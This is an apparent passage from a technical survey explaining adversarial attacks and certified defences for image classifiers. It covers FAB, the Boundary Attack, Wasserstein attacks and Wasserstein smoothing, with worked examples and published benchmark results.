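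The ellipse example, with g(x, y) = x² + 4y² − 4 and a start at (1, 0.5), shows the difference in ℓ1. When y could not exceed 0.8, DeepFool's clipped step ended at (1, 0.8) with the label unchanged. The tangent reaches zero where 2(x − 1) + 4(y − 0.5) = 2. The box-constrained projection also raises y to its limit of 0.8, which contributes 1.2 of the required 2, but then raises x by 0.4 to contribute the remaining 0.8. At the resulting point, (1.4, 0.8), g = 0.52, so the label changes.

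In ℓ2, each value moves in proportion to its weight until it reaches its limit, and the other values move further to make up the difference. In ℓ∞, all values move by the same amount until they reach their limits. Sorting takes most of the time in both cases, so the projection takes on the order of d log d time for d pixel values, which is little compared with a pass through a large network. If the hyperplane doesn't intersect the valid range, FAB moves to the corner of the range closest to the hyperplane.

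The projection comes from *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation* (Hein and Andriushchenko, 2017), whose main result is a lower bound on the distance to the boundary. With two classes, the bound is the score gap divided by the largest gradient norm in a ball around the input, as long as this quotient does not exceed the ball's radius. For the ellipse, with no limit on y, the best choice of ball gives a bound of about 0.298. The true minimum distance is 0.350, and DeepFool's perturbation has length 0.447. An attack can improve on 0.447 by finding a shorter perturbation, but it gives no information about the lower bound.

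### Mixing in a projection from the original image

FAB projects the current point onto the hyperplane, as DeepFool does, and then projects the original image x₀ onto it too. If the linear approximation were exact, the second projection would be the point on the boundary closest to x₀.

The approximation is most reliable near the current point, however, and x₀ may be some way off. FAB therefore takes a weighted average of the two projections. Let δ be the step from the current point x to the hyperplane, and δ₀ the step from x₀ to it. The weight on the original image's projection is

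α = min( ‖δ‖ / (‖δ‖ + ‖δ₀‖), α_max )

with α_max = 0.1 for MNIST and CIFAR-10. When the current point is already close to the boundary, ‖δ‖ is small, so α is small and the point hardly moves. The cap stops the pull towards x₀ from dominating when the current point is far from the boundary.

The full update is

x_new = clip( (1 − α)(x + ηδ) + α(x₀ + ηδ₀) )

where η is an extrapolation factor, set to 1.05 for those two datasets. It serves the same purpose as DeepFool's overshoot. With η = 1, the average of the two projections lies on the hyperplane and within the pixel range, so the clipping has no effect. With a larger η, clipping may be necessary.

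### Going back and trying again

When an iteration produces a wrong label, FAB records the point if it is the closest adversarial example so far, and then moves back towards the original image:

x ← (1 − β)x₀ + βx, with β = 0.9

This backward step removes a tenth of the perturbation. The next iteration starts from the resulting point, which is near the boundary but closer to x₀, and makes a new linear approximation there. By repeating these steps, the attack follows the boundary towards the original image.

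In the ellipse example, now without the limit on y and with η = 1, the first iteration is the same as DeepFool's, because the current point and the original image coincide. It reaches (1.2, 0.9), where the label has changed. FAB continues as follows:

1. The backward step gives 0.1 · (1, 0.5) + 0.9 · (1.2, 0.9) = (1.18, 0.86).
2. There g ≈ 0.351 and the gradient is (2.36, 6.88).
3. Projecting (1.18, 0.86) onto the new tangent line gives about (1.164, 0.814), a step of length 0.048.
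4. Projecting (1, 0.5) onto the same line gives about (1.114, 0.832), a step of length 0.351.
5. The ratio 0.048 / (0.048 + 0.351) is 0.12, so the cap applies and α = 0.1.
6. The mixed point is about (1.159, 0.816), at distance 0.354 from the original.

The label is still changed there, since g ≈ 0.008. Two more iterations bring smaller gains:

| Iteration | Point reached | Distance from (1, 0.5) | After the backward step |
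|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1.2, 0.9) | 0.447 | (1.18, 0.86) |
| 2 | (1.159, 0.816) | 0.354 | (1.143, 0.785) |
| 3 | (1.152, 0.818) | 0.353 | (1.137, 0.786) |
| 4 | (1.146, 0.820) | 0.352 | – |

Most of the improvement comes from the backward step and the new tangent. Without the pull towards the original, the second iteration would have reached a distance of 0.355. With α = 1, it would have reached 0.351, which is better than the actual rule, but this boundary is very smooth and the original image is close by, and neither is guaranteed for a neural network.

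After the last iteration, FAB searches the line between x₀ and the best adversarial example for the place where the label changes. It computes where the score difference would be zero if it varied linearly along that line, then checks the label there. The new point replaces whichever end of the line has the same label. Three such steps need only three forward passes. They do not help on the ellipse, because this g curves upwards and every estimate lands just inside the original class. By then, however, the excess along that line is only about 0.001.

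The whole attack can also start again from a random point. Put together, it runs like this:

1. Start at the original image on the first run. On later runs, start at a random point whose distance from the original is half the length of the best perturbation so far, or half a preset radius if there is none or the radius is smaller.
2. Linearise the boundary with every rival class and choose the nearest hyperplane.
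3. Project the current point and the original image onto it, within the pixel range.
4. Compute α and mix the two extrapolated steps.
5. If the label has changed, save the point if it is the closest so far, and take the backward step.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5, usually 100 times, and begin another run if any remain.
7. Apply the final search to the best adversarial example.

FAB has no step size to tune. Croce and Hein used the same values for its other settings across all three norms, but for the larger photographs of Restricted ImageNet they lowered α_max to 0.05 and raised η to 1.3.

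### Why rescaling the logits changes nothing

Croce and Hein prove that FAB returns the same adversarial example when all the logits are multiplied by a constant factor. The factor cancels when FAB computes its hyperplanes, as it does in a DeepFool step. Later steps depend only on the positions of points and hyperplanes, except for the final search, which uses a ratio of score differences, where the factor also cancels. Adding the same constant to all the logits has no effect either, because it drops out of the differences.

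PGD on the cross-entropy loss can stall after such a rescaling because computers round very small probabilities to 0. The gradient of that loss is a weighted sum of the logits' gradients. Each rival class's weight is its probability, and the true class's weight is its probability minus 1. Suppose the logits are 4.1 for "cat", the true class, and 3.8 for "dog", and both are multiplied by 1,000. The gap becomes 300, and the probability of "dog" is about e⁻³⁰⁰, far below the smallest positive number in the usual 32-bit format. The computer stores it as 0 and the probability of "cat" as 1, so every weight is 0 and so is the gradient. An ℓ∞ attack uses only the gradient's sign, so it could still use a tiny gradient, but zero has no sign, so PGD does not move.

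### The test on Pang and colleagues' defence

*Rethinking Softmax Cross-Entropy Loss for Adversarial Robustness* (Pang, Xu and colleagues, 2019) proposed a defence that turned out to have this problem. It fixes a centre for each class in the network's feature space (the values in its last layer before the logits). The centres all have the same length and lie as far apart as possible. Instead of the cross-entropy, training minimises half the squared distance between each image's features and its class's centre. Clustering the features tightly was meant to give the network enough examples in each region to learn robust predictions. Without adversarial training, the paper's ResNet-110 kept 31.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD adapted to the new loss, at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255.

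Croce and Hein attacked the same network at the same budget. They ran PGD on the cross-entropy loss with two step sizes, first on the original network and then with its logits divided by a million:

| Attack | Step size | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | ε/10 | 90.2% |
| PGD | ε/2 | 90.2% |
| PGD, rescaled logits | ε/10 | 12.9% |
| PGD, rescaled logits | ε/2 | 2.5% |
| FAB | none | 0.3% |

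At the larger step size, rescaling alone lowered PGD's figure from 90.2% to 2.5%. FAB needed neither the rescaling nor a choice of step size.

The logits are large because the class centres are far apart. Pang and colleagues used ten classes and centres of length 10, so the squared distance between two centres is about 222. Suppose each logit is half the negative squared distance from the image's features to a class centre. If the features sit on the correct centre, the logit for that class is about 111 higher than any other. The other classes' probabilities are then around 10⁻⁴⁸, which rounds to 0.

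This doesn't explain the 31.4%, because Pang and colleagues knew that cross-entropy was unsuitable and had replaced it. They had also run more iterations and random restarts, and tried SPSA, a black-box attack that estimates gradients from random samples. On a smaller network, accuracy under SPSA fell from 57% to 37% as they increased the number of samples, close to the 36% under ten-step PGD. They took this agreement as evidence against gradient masking. But both attacks used the same objective, which pushes the features away from the true class's centre without steering them towards any other. To cause a wrong label, the paper's appendix recommends using the difference between the distances to the nearest rival class's centre and to the true one. Pang and colleagues used that objective only in the Carlini-Wagner attack, which needed an average ℓ2 perturbation of 0.17 on the smaller network,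 against 0.07 for an ordinary network and 0.63 for an adversarially trained one. The defence therefore already looked much weaker in that test. FAB also follows score differences, which probably explains much of its success.

Croce and Hein conclude that the new loss is ineffective as a defence on its own. It did better when combined with adversarial training. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) attacked a ResNet-32 trained with both and found a robust accuracy of about 44%, where Pang and colleagues had reported 55%.

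### What each addition to DeepFool contributes

To find out which changes matter, Croce and Hein ran partial versions of FAB on an MNIST network trained against ℓ∞ attacks. Adding only the pull towards the original image, without the backward step, already beat DeepFool. With the backward step in place, versions without the pull did worse than versions with it, both for a single run and for 100 restarts. Restarts helped in either case. The complete attack was the strongest, as these robust accuracies for the same network show:

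| ℓ∞ budget | DeepFool | FAB, 1 run | FAB, 10 runs | FAB, 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 93.9% | 91.2% | 89.2% | 88.5% |
| 0.325 | 92.5% | 86.2% | 83.1% | 81.3% |
| 0.35 | 89.8% | 48.7% | 32.0% | 23.8% |

The experiment covers one network and one norm, but the average perturbations on other networks show the same pattern. On an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the average ℓ2 perturbation was 0.21 for FAB and 0.28 for DeepFool. On the ℓ∞-trained MNIST network, the averages were 1.12 and 4.95, so an evaluator relying on DeepFool would have overestimated that network's ℓ2 robustness by a factor of more than four.

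### FAB against the other attacks

The main comparison used three networks for each of three datasets: one trained normally, one trained against ℓ∞ attacks and one trained against ℓ2 attacks. One of the datasets, Restricted ImageNet, groups ImageNet photographs into a few broad classes. Croce and Hein attacked every network at five budgets in each of three norms, 135 combinations in all, using 500 or 1,000 test images.

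The FAB paper tries to make its comparison with PGD fair. Each iteration of FAB needs two forward passes and one backward pass, while PGD needs one of each, so the paper gives PGD 150 iterations for every 100 of FAB. It also chooses PGD's step size for each norm by testing six values on several of the networks, and notes that this favours PGD.

The table gives robust accuracy averaged over networks and budgets, so a lower figure means a stronger attack. The ℓ1 rows use SparseFool instead of DeepFool. The last column shows the strongest specialised attack, which is the Linear Region Attack for ℓ2 and EAD (an elastic-net attack) for ℓ1.

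| Datasets and norm | DeepFool | PGD | FAB | Specialised attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST and CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 58.8% | 46.1% | 45.5% | – |
| MNIST and CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 56.1% | 44.9% | 35.6% | 37.0% |
| MNIST and CIFAR-10, ℓ1 | 64.5% | 49.5% | 29.5% | 35.8% |
| Restricted ImageNet, ℓ∞ | 35.6% | 26.9% | 27.8% | – |
| Restricted ImageNet, ℓ2 | 45.7% | 31.8% | 33.2% | – |
| Restricted ImageNet, ℓ1 | 71.3% | 40.6% | 38.1% | – |

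PGD and FAB each used 100 restarts on MNIST and CIFAR-10. On Restricted ImageNet, they used five for ℓ1 and ten for the other norms. With only ten restarts on MNIST and CIFAR-10, FAB's averages were 46.2%, 36.4% and 33.3%, and in ℓ2 and ℓ1 it still did better than PGD with 100 restarts.

A single network accounts for much of the gap in ℓ2 and ℓ1. It is the MNIST network trained against ℓ∞ attacks, on which most gradient-based attacks in the other two norms fail:

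| ℓ2 budget | DeepFool | Carlini-Wagner | PGD | Linear Region Attack | FAB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 88.8% | 89.8% | 73.6% | 65.4% |
| 2 | 91.6% | 64.4% | 57.8% | 3.2% | 0.2% |
| 3 | 84.6% | 46.8% | 13.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Under PGD, the network still appears to get more than half the images right at a budget of 2, but it has almost no robustness left. Croce and Hein recomputed the averages without this network. FAB still came first, but its lead over the specialised attacks shrank to 0.7 points in ℓ2 (39.6% against 40.3%) and 0.5 points in ℓ1 (32.1% against 32.6%). On most networks, FAB is about as strong as the best attack designed for each norm. Its advantage is that one algorithm achieves this for all three norms and also works on the network where most of the other attacks fail.

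PGD struggled on CIFAR-10 as well as MNIST. When the ℓ1 budget rose from 12.5 to 20, the ℓ∞-trained CIFAR-10 network's robust accuracy under PGD fell only from 33.9% to 32.8%, while under FAB it fell from 8.7% to 1.3%. It is a warning sign that an attack is failing when a larger budget brings almost no new successes.

### Where FAB lost

PGD was the better attack on Restricted ImageNet in two of the norms, giving the lowest robust accuracy in 13 of the 15 combinations for ℓ∞ and 14 of the 15 for ℓ2, counting ties. The margins were small, averaging 0.9 points for ℓ∞ and 1.5 for ℓ2 and never exceeding 3.4. Still, Restricted ImageNet has the most realistic images of the three datasets, so these results matter more than the averages on handwritten digits.

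FAB's worst result was in the ℓ∞ norm, on the MNIST network trained to resist ℓ∞ attacks. At a budget of 0.325, just above the 0.3 used in training, PGD reduced robust accuracy to 64.7%, while FAB reduced it only to 81.3%. A variant of PGD called the Distributionally Adversarial Attack did slightly better than PGD, at 64.2%. At the standard budget of 0.3, the three attacks were within about a point of each other. EAD also found shorter ℓ1 perturbations than FAB on both adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, averaging 5.79 against FAB's 6.03 on one and 7.94 against 8.05 on the other.

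### Running time

Croce and Hein report the following total times, in seconds, for computing robust accuracy at five budgets on 1,000 images from MNIST or CIFAR-10, or on 50 from Restricted ImageNet.

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, ℓ∞ or ℓ2 | 3,825 | 31,900 | 4,738 |
| PGD, ℓ1 | 14,106 | 70,110 | 24,158 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 944 | 3,691 | – |
| EAD | 606 | 3,398 | – |
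| FAB, 10 restarts | 161 | 1,209 | 2,268 |
| FAB, 100 restarts | 1,613 | 12,093 | – |

The FAB time for Restricted ImageNet is for ℓ∞ or ℓ2. The ℓ1 run used more iterations and fewer restarts, and took 3,146 seconds.

PGD has to run once for each budget, so its times include five runs. For a single budget, its time is a fifth of the total, or 765 seconds on MNIST and 6,380 on CIFAR-10, and FAB takes about twice as long as PGD with the same number of restarts. Croce and Hein acknowledge that even with five budgets, PGD could save time by skipping images it had already broken at a smaller budget. They maintain that FAB with ten restarts would still be much faster than PGD with 100.

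FAB is slower at a single budget even though the two attacks made equal numbers of passes through the network. Part of the extra time goes to the projection, and part probably goes to the gradients, because FAB's "one backward pass" has to produce a gradient for every class.

### The targeted version for many classes

At every iteration, FAB needs the gradient of every logit with respect to every pixel value to find the nearest hyperplane. For CIFAR-10, that is 10 by 3,072 numbers per image. For ImageNet, with 1,000 classes and the usual 224 by 224 pixels in three colours, it is about 150 million numbers, or roughly 600 megabytes, per image.

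The targeted version, FAB-T, avoids this by choosing the target class in advance. It projects onto the linearised boundary between the original class and the target, so it needs only the gradient of one score difference, however many classes there are. The first run targets the class with the second-highest score on the original image, the next run targets the class with the third-highest, and so on. Any wrong label counts as a success, even if it isn't the target class.

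Croce and Hein compared FAB, run with five restarts, to FAB-T, run with nine target classes. FAB-T gave a lower robust accuracy on 29 of 32 CIFAR-10 networks. The difference was usually below one percentage point, but on one network it was 4.7 points (42.5% against 47.2%). On MNIST, FAB-T was weaker on eight of nine networks, by up to 2.3 points.

FAB-T probably does better than ordinary FAB because it has to try nine boundaries. Ordinary FAB always heads for whichever boundary looks nearest in the linear approximation, so different restarts can end up at the same one. FAB-T also had nine runs to FAB's five, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of choosing targets. AutoAttack uses the targeted version.

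### Defences that defeat FAB

In the paper that introduced FAB, Croce and Hein call it resistant to gradient masking and say that it shows no severe failures. Their later experiments with FAB-T support a narrower claim, that FAB and FAB-T are immune to masking caused by the scale of the logits. The benefit also appears against a defence by Atzmon and colleagues, who had not adjusted the logits. An improved PGD on the cross-entropy loss left 79.7% robust accuracy, while FAB-T left 40.7%.

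Other kinds of masking defeat FAB and FAB-T. One defence, by Xiao and colleagues, keeps only the largest activations in each layer. This makes the classifier's output jump as the input changes, so the linear approximation is useless even a short distance away. FAB and FAB-T found no adversarial examples for the images that the network had classified correctly, so its accuracy stayed at 79.3%. Square Attack, a black-box attack based on random search, reduced it to 20.4%. On a defence by Chan and colleagues, accuracy was 58.1% under FAB-T but 0.5% under a version of PGD with a scale-invariant loss.

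FAB also has difficulty with randomised defences, which give different outputs for the same image, because it looks for a point as close to the boundary as possible. A slight random change in the classifier can put that point back in the original class. Croce and Hein therefore left FAB out of most of their tests on randomised defences. The exception was three versions of a classifier called JEM, which kept 63% to 66% robust accuracy against FAB at a budget of 8/255, compared with 7% to 12% against the improved PGD.

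Storing the image can have a similar effect. Pixel values in an ordinary image file are whole numbers, so an attacker has to round the result, and rounding can undo or enlarge a very small perturbation. Zhang and colleagues measured this for their own attack, Boundary Projection. It first crosses the boundary, then moves along it, at right angles to the loss gradient, to get closer to the original image. On ImageNet, with 20 iterations, the average ℓ2 perturbation was 1.44 when they rounded only at the end and 0.35 when they rounded at every iteration and adjusted the step lengths to compensate. They did not test FAB, but its update also works with unrounded values, so its distances should be read as distances between unrounded images.

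### The Boundary Attack is a different algorithm

FAB is easy to confuse with the Boundary Attack, which Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, designed for an attacker who sees only the final label. It uses no gradients or logits. It starts from an image that already has a wrong label, typically random noise, and works its way towards the original:

1. Draw a random direction and move a short way along it, keeping the same distance from the original image.
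2. If the label is still wrong, take a small step towards the original.
3. Keep the new point if the label is still wrong, and otherwise discard it.

The attack adjusts the lengths of both its random sideways steps and its steps towards the original input. Near a flat boundary, about half of the sideways steps should leave the input misclassified, so the attack shortens them if far fewer do. It stops when the steps towards the original are close to zero.

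Brendel and colleagues found that its perturbations were competitive with those of gradient-based attacks. They measured the median squared ℓ2 perturbation per pixel value, with these results:

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 0.0043 | 0.0000058 | 0.000000075 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.0022 | 0.0000075 | 0.00000022 |
| Boundary Attack | 0.0036 | 0.0000056 | 0.00000010 |

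Both FAB and the Boundary Attack follow the decision boundary towards the original image. FAB uses gradients to estimate where the boundary is, while the Boundary Attack finds it by trial and error, which takes many more calls to the classifier. Because the Boundary Attack doesn't use gradients, a defence cannot stop it merely by masking them, and Brendel and colleagues used it to break defensive distillation.

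## The first Wasserstein attack: moving pixel mass within a budget

DeepFool, FAB and PGD all measure a perturbation with an ℓp norm, which ignores where the pixels are. Shuffling a perturbation's entries leaves its norm unchanged, although a person might see a slightly moved edge before the shuffle and scattered specks after it. Moving a photograph one pixel to the right is hardly noticeable, but it can turn a black pixel beside a sharp edge white, which is the largest ℓ∞ change possible.

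In *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples via Projected Sinkhorn Iterations*, Wong, Schmidt and Kolter (2019) proposed measuring the change by its Wasserstein distance instead. This is the least total movement of brightness needed to turn one image into the other, measured as the amount moved times the distance. A small budget therefore allows slight shifts, rotations and distortions. The images within a given Wasserstein distance of the original also form a convex set, called a Wasserstein ball, so PGD can project onto it as it does onto an ℓp ball.

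### Transport plans and their cost

The Wasserstein distance compares two piles of equal mass, so the first step is to divide each pixel value by the image's total, which makes the values add up to 1. Let x be the original image, z the altered one and n the number of pixels.

A transport plan Π is an n by n table in which Πᵢⱼ is the mass that moves from pixel i to pixel j. No entry is negative, row i adds up to xᵢ, and column j adds up to zⱼ. The cost matrix C has the same shape, and Cᵢⱼ is the cost of moving one unit of mass from i to j. Wong and colleagues use the straight-line distance between the two pixels, so mass that stays where it is costs nothing. The Wasserstein distance is the cost of the cheapest plan:

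W(x, z) = min over Π of Σᵢⱼ Πᵢⱼ Cᵢⱼ

In a colour image, mass moves only within its own colour channel.

If a row of 11 pixels has all its mass, 1, on the first pixel, moving that mass to the next pixel gives a Wasserstein distance of 1. If 0.3 of the mass instead spreads evenly over the other ten pixels, each receives 0.03. Those pixels are 1 to 10 steps from the first, so the Wasserstein distance is 0.03 · (1 + 2 + … + 10) = 1.65.

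| Change to the row | Wasserstein | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move all the mass by one pixel | 1 | 1 | 1.41 | 2 |
| Move all the mass by ten pixels | 10 | 1 | 1.41 | 2 |
| Spread 0.3 over the other ten pixels | 1.65 | 0.3 | 0.31 | 0.6 |

Under all three ℓp norms, the faint haze in the last row is a much smaller change than the one-pixel shift, and a one-pixel shift is the same size as a ten-pixel shift. Under the Wasserstein distance, the one-pixel shift is the smallest of the three changes.

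A Wasserstein budget of 0.1 allows an attacker to move 10% of an image's mass by one pixel, or 5% by two.

### The attack loop

The attack is PGD with a different projection:

1. Take the same gradient step as PGD with an ℓ∞ budget, and call the result w.
2. Find the image z that is closest to w in ℓ2 distance and lies within Wasserstein distance ε of the original x.
3. Scale z back to the original total brightness and clip it to the valid pixel range.
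4. Stop if the label is wrong. Otherwise return to step 1, increasing ε after every ten iterations.

The attack works within a fixed budget ε at any given time, but it increases ε until the label changes. It therefore returns a distance for each image, like a minimum-norm attack.

Step 2 is the hard part. Projecting onto an ℓ∞ ball only means clipping each pixel separately. To check whether z lies in a Wasserstein ball, an algorithm has to find a transport plan that is cheap enough, so it must search for z and Π together:

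minimise ½‖w − z‖₂²

subject to Π ≥ 0, rows of Π adding up to x, columns adding up to z, and Σᵢⱼ Πᵢⱼ Cᵢⱼ ≤ ε

This is a convex quadratic program, which standard solvers can handle when it is small. But Π has n² entries, which is 614,656 for an MNIST digit and about 2.5 billion for one colour channel of a 224 by 224 photograph. The attack also needs a new projection at every step.

### The entropy term

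Wong and colleagues solve an easier problem that is close to the original. They add an entropy term to the quantity being minimised:

½‖w − z‖₂² + (1/λ) Σᵢⱼ Πᵢⱼ log Πᵢⱼ

The extra term is lower when the plan spreads mass over many entries. A large λ makes the term less important and brings the answer closer to the exact projection. The advantage is that the best plan now has a known form:

Πᵢⱼ = exp(αᵢ) · exp(−ψCᵢⱼ − 1) · exp(βⱼ)

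The dual variables α, β and ψ enforce the row sums, the column sums and the budget, respectively. Since α has one value per row, β has one per column and ψ is a single number, the algorithm needs only 2n + 1 numbers to describe the plan, or 1,569 for an MNIST digit.

The method takes its name from Sinkhorn iteration, an older algorithm for approximate optimal transport that alternately rescales the rows and columns of a table until their sums are right. Projected Sinkhorn iteration repeats three updates until the variables settle:

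- **Rows.** αᵢ = log xᵢ − log Σⱼ exp(βⱼ − ψCᵢⱼ − 1). This makes row i add up to exactly xᵢ.
- **Columns.** βⱼ = λwⱼ − lambertW( λ exp(λwⱼ) Σᵢ exp(αᵢ − ψCᵢⱼ − 1) ), where lambertW is the inverse of the function u·eᵘ. This makes column j add up to zⱼ, with z = w − β/λ.
- **Budget.** ψ ← ψ + (Σᵢⱼ ΠᵢⱼCᵢⱼ − ε) / Σᵢⱼ ΠᵢⱼCᵢⱼ². This is a step of Newton's method, and the algorithm shortens it if ψ would become negative.

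The variable ψ sets the penalty on distance. When the plan's transport cost exceeds ε, ψ rises, and the factor exp(−ψCᵢⱼ) shrinks the mass moved over long distances faster than the mass moved over short ones. When the transport cost is below ε, ψ falls, possibly to zero.

An image with two pixels, each of mass 0.5, shows what the entropy term does. Suppose that the gradient step has produced w = (0.4, 0.6) and that the budget is 0.1. Moving 0.1 from left to right costs exactly 0.1, so w is already in the ball and the exact projection would return it unchanged. With λ = 10, the three updates settle at α = (0.52, −0.12), β = (−0.39, 0.39) and ψ = 2.43, which gives this plan:

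| | To the left pixel | To the right pixel |
|---|---|---|
| From the left pixel | 0.4195 | 0.0805 |
| From the right pixel | 0.0195 | 0.4805 |

The plan moves 0.0805 to the right and 0.0195 to the left. Together these moves use the whole budget, but they partly cancel out, so the new image is (0.439, 0.561). Its true Wasserstein distance from the original is only 0.061.

With λ = 1,000, the distance would be 0.0987, so almost none of the budget would be wasted. Wong and colleagues used 1,000 for MNIST and 3,000 for CIFAR-10, but their pixels hold much less mass than the two in this example. Dividing all the masses and the budget by 100 has the same effect as dividing λ by 100. For pixels of mass 0.005, as in a digit spread evenly over 200 pixels, λ = 1,000 is therefore as wasteful as λ = 10 is here. This never makes the attack exceed its budget, but it may leave much of it unused. Wu, Wang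 and Yu later confirmed this in *Stronger and Faster Wasserstein Adversarial Attacks* (2020) by measuring the projections.

### Limiting how far mass can move

The updates still involve sums over all n² pairs of pixels. Wong and colleagues shorten these sums by allowing mass to move only within a k by k window around its starting pixel. With the 5 by 5 window of their main experiments, mass can move at most two pixels horizontally and two vertically. Each pixel then has 25 possible destinations, whatever the size of the image, so the computation per iteration grows in proportion to nk² instead of n².

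The number of entries in the plan falls from 614,656 to at most 19,600 for an MNIST digit, and from about 2.5 billion to 1.25 million for one channel of a 224 by 224 photograph.

A plan within the limit is still a valid transport plan, so the altered image stays within the Wasserstein ball. The only drawback is that the attack can miss adversarial examples that need longer moves, such as the haze in the 11-pixel row. This probably matters little at small budgets, because long moves use up the budget quickly.

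### Results on MNIST and CIFAR-10

On MNIST, Wong and colleagues attacked four networks: one with ordinary training, one that turned each pixel fully black or white before classifying the image, one certified against ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.1, and one adversarially trained with the Wasserstein attack. As the radius grew, accuracy fell to zero on every network except the last. The certified network stayed accurate at larger radii than the first two.

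MNIST digits needed fairly large changes. In *Improved Image Wasserstein Attacks and Defenses*, Hu, Salman and colleagues (2020) reran the attack on an ordinary MNIST network and found that it needed an average radius of 0.443, equivalent to moving 44% of the mass by one pixel.

CIFAR-10 networks were far more fragile. On an ordinary ResNet-18, a radius of 0.01 was enough to fool the network on a quarter of the images. The accuracies at a radius of 0.1 were:

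| CIFAR-10 network | No attack | Radius 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.7% | 3% |
| Certified against ℓ∞ changes of 2/255 | 66% | 61% |
| Adversarial training with the Wasserstein attack | 81% | 76% |

The certified network lost only five points, although it wasn't trained to resist Wasserstein changes. Its certificate doesn't explain this, because a Wasserstein budget of 0.1 allows individual pixels to change by much more than 2/255. It was also smaller than the ResNet-18, so the first two rows differ in more than the type of training. The result suggests that ℓ∞ robustness carries over to Wasserstein attacks to some extent, but doesn't guarantee it.

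Adversarial training gave the highest accuracy under attack but lowered accuracy on unaltered images by about 14 points. To save time, Wong and colleagues trained with a weaker version of the attack, using 50 iterations per example.

The two high figures in the last column greatly overstated robustness to this kind of change. Hu and colleagues found that the attack often used less than half of its budget, that clipping could push an image out of the ball, and that the definition did not account for changes in total brightness.

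### Why interval bounds fail

A certified defence would avoid this dependence on the strength of the attack. Many certified defences of the time used interval bounds. They start from the lowest and highest value each pixel can take, then compute the resulting range for every unit in the network, layer by layer. If the lowest possible score for the predicted class is above the highest possible score for every other class, the label cannot change.

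For an ℓ∞ ball the starting ranges are exact, since each pixel can change by up to ε independently. Wong and colleagues point out that for a Wasserstein ball they become vacuous. For example, the pixel values in a 32 by 32 greyscale image with an average value of 0.5 add up to 512. Turning one black pixel white requires one unit of brightness, which the neighbouring pixels can usually supply. Moving that unit by one pixel adds 1/512, or about 0.002, to the Wasserstein distance, so a radius of 0.1 allows about fifty such moves.

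Almost any single pixel can therefore take any value from 0 to 1, and the interval method has to start with the full range for each one. Together, those ranges include every possible image, so a network could pass the test only by giving all images the same label.

The attacker can't change all the pixels this way at once, because they share one budget. The intervals passed to the first layer don't include that constraint. The radius would have to be below about 0.00006 to keep every pixel of this image within 8/255 of its original value.

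### Wasserstein smoothing

*Wasserstein Smoothing* (Levine and Feizi, 2019) introduced the first certified defence for this threat model. It builds on randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and returns the most common label. If one label wins by a large enough margin, a small change to the image cannot change the result. However, existing certificates covered ℓp distances between images, not Wasserstein distances.

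They solve this by describing a change as the flow of mass between neighbouring pixels. The 11-pixel row has ten gaps between neighbours, and the flow across each gap is the total mass that crosses it from left to right. Moving all the mass by one pixel gives the flows (1, 0, …, 0), whose absolute values sum to 1. Spreading 0.3 over the other ten pixels gives 0.3 across the first gap, 0.27 across the second, and so on down to 0.03, for a total of 1.65. These totals are the Wasserstein distances calculated earlier. In one dimension, the Wasserstein distance is always the ℓ1 norm of the flows.

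A two-dimensional image has a flow for every pair of horizontally or vertically adjacent pixels, so an MNIST digit has 1,512. Different sets of flows can now produce the same change. For example, sending 0.1 of pixel mass around a square of four pixels leaves the image unchanged but has an ℓ1 norm of 0.4. Levine and Feizi prove that the Wasserstein distance between two images equals the smallest ℓ1 norm of any set of flows that turns one into the other. A certificate for ℓ1 changes to the flows is therefore also a certificate for Wasserstein changes to the image.

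This equality uses the distance between pixels along rows and columns, so a diagonal step has length 2. In the attack by Wong and colleagues, it has length √2. The two distances differ by a factor of at most √2, so Levine and Feizi divide their certified radii by √2 to make them hold for that attack too.

The smoothed classifier works as follows:

1. Draw independent noise with standard deviation σ for every flow, from a Laplace distribution.
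2. Apply these flows to the image, so that whatever one pixel gains, a neighbour loses.
3. Classify the noisy image with an ordinary network trained on images with the same kind of noise.
4. Repeat 10,000 times and return the most common label, or abstain if the vote is too close.

Laplace noise suits ℓ1 changes because an attacker who shifts the flows by a total of ρ can change the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most exp(√2ρ/σ). In the worst case, the winning class's probability shrinks by that factor and another class's grows by it, so the label is safe if the winning class's probability is at least exp(2√2ρ/σ) times the next largest.

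In practice, Levine and Feizi estimate only the winner's share. They calculate a lower bound p on it with 95% confidence and assume that all the remaining votes could go to a single rival. After the division by √2, the certified radius is

(σ/4) · ln( p / (1 − p) )

With σ = 0.01 and p = 0.99, this gives 0.0115. The number of samples limits the radius to roughly 2σ, because p is only about 0.9997 even if all 10,000 votes agree.

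### The certified radii

The next table compares smoothing in the space of flows with a simpler method, which adds independent Laplace noise to each pixel and converts the resulting ℓ1 certificate into a Wasserstein one. The median radius is the largest radius at which at least half of the MNIST test images have a certificate for the correct label.

| σ | Accuracy, flow noise | Median radius, flow noise | Accuracy, pixel noise | Median radius, pixel noise |
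|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 98.7% | 0.0101 | 98.9% | 0.0062 |
| 0.01 | 98.0% | 0.0132 | 97.4% | 0.0053 |
| 0.02 | 94.0% | 0.0095 | 91.1% | 0.0030 |
| 0.05 | 74.2% | 0 | 61.4% | 0 |

At σ = 0.005, the median radius of 0.0101 is the highest value the formula can return with 10,000 samples, so at least half the digits must have received nearly unanimous votes. More samples would have raised their radii. At higher noise levels, the underlying network's errors become the main limit on the radius.

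The best median radius with flow noise is about twice the best with pixel noise. A factor of √2 comes from the conversion, which divides the radius from pixel noise by 2, because moving a mass m by one pixel can produce a perturbation with an ℓ1 norm of 2m, but divides the radius from flow noise by only √2. The rest comes from better predictions on noisy images. At σ = 0.01, the underlying network correctly classified 95.0% of images with flow noise but only 89.3% with pixel noise.

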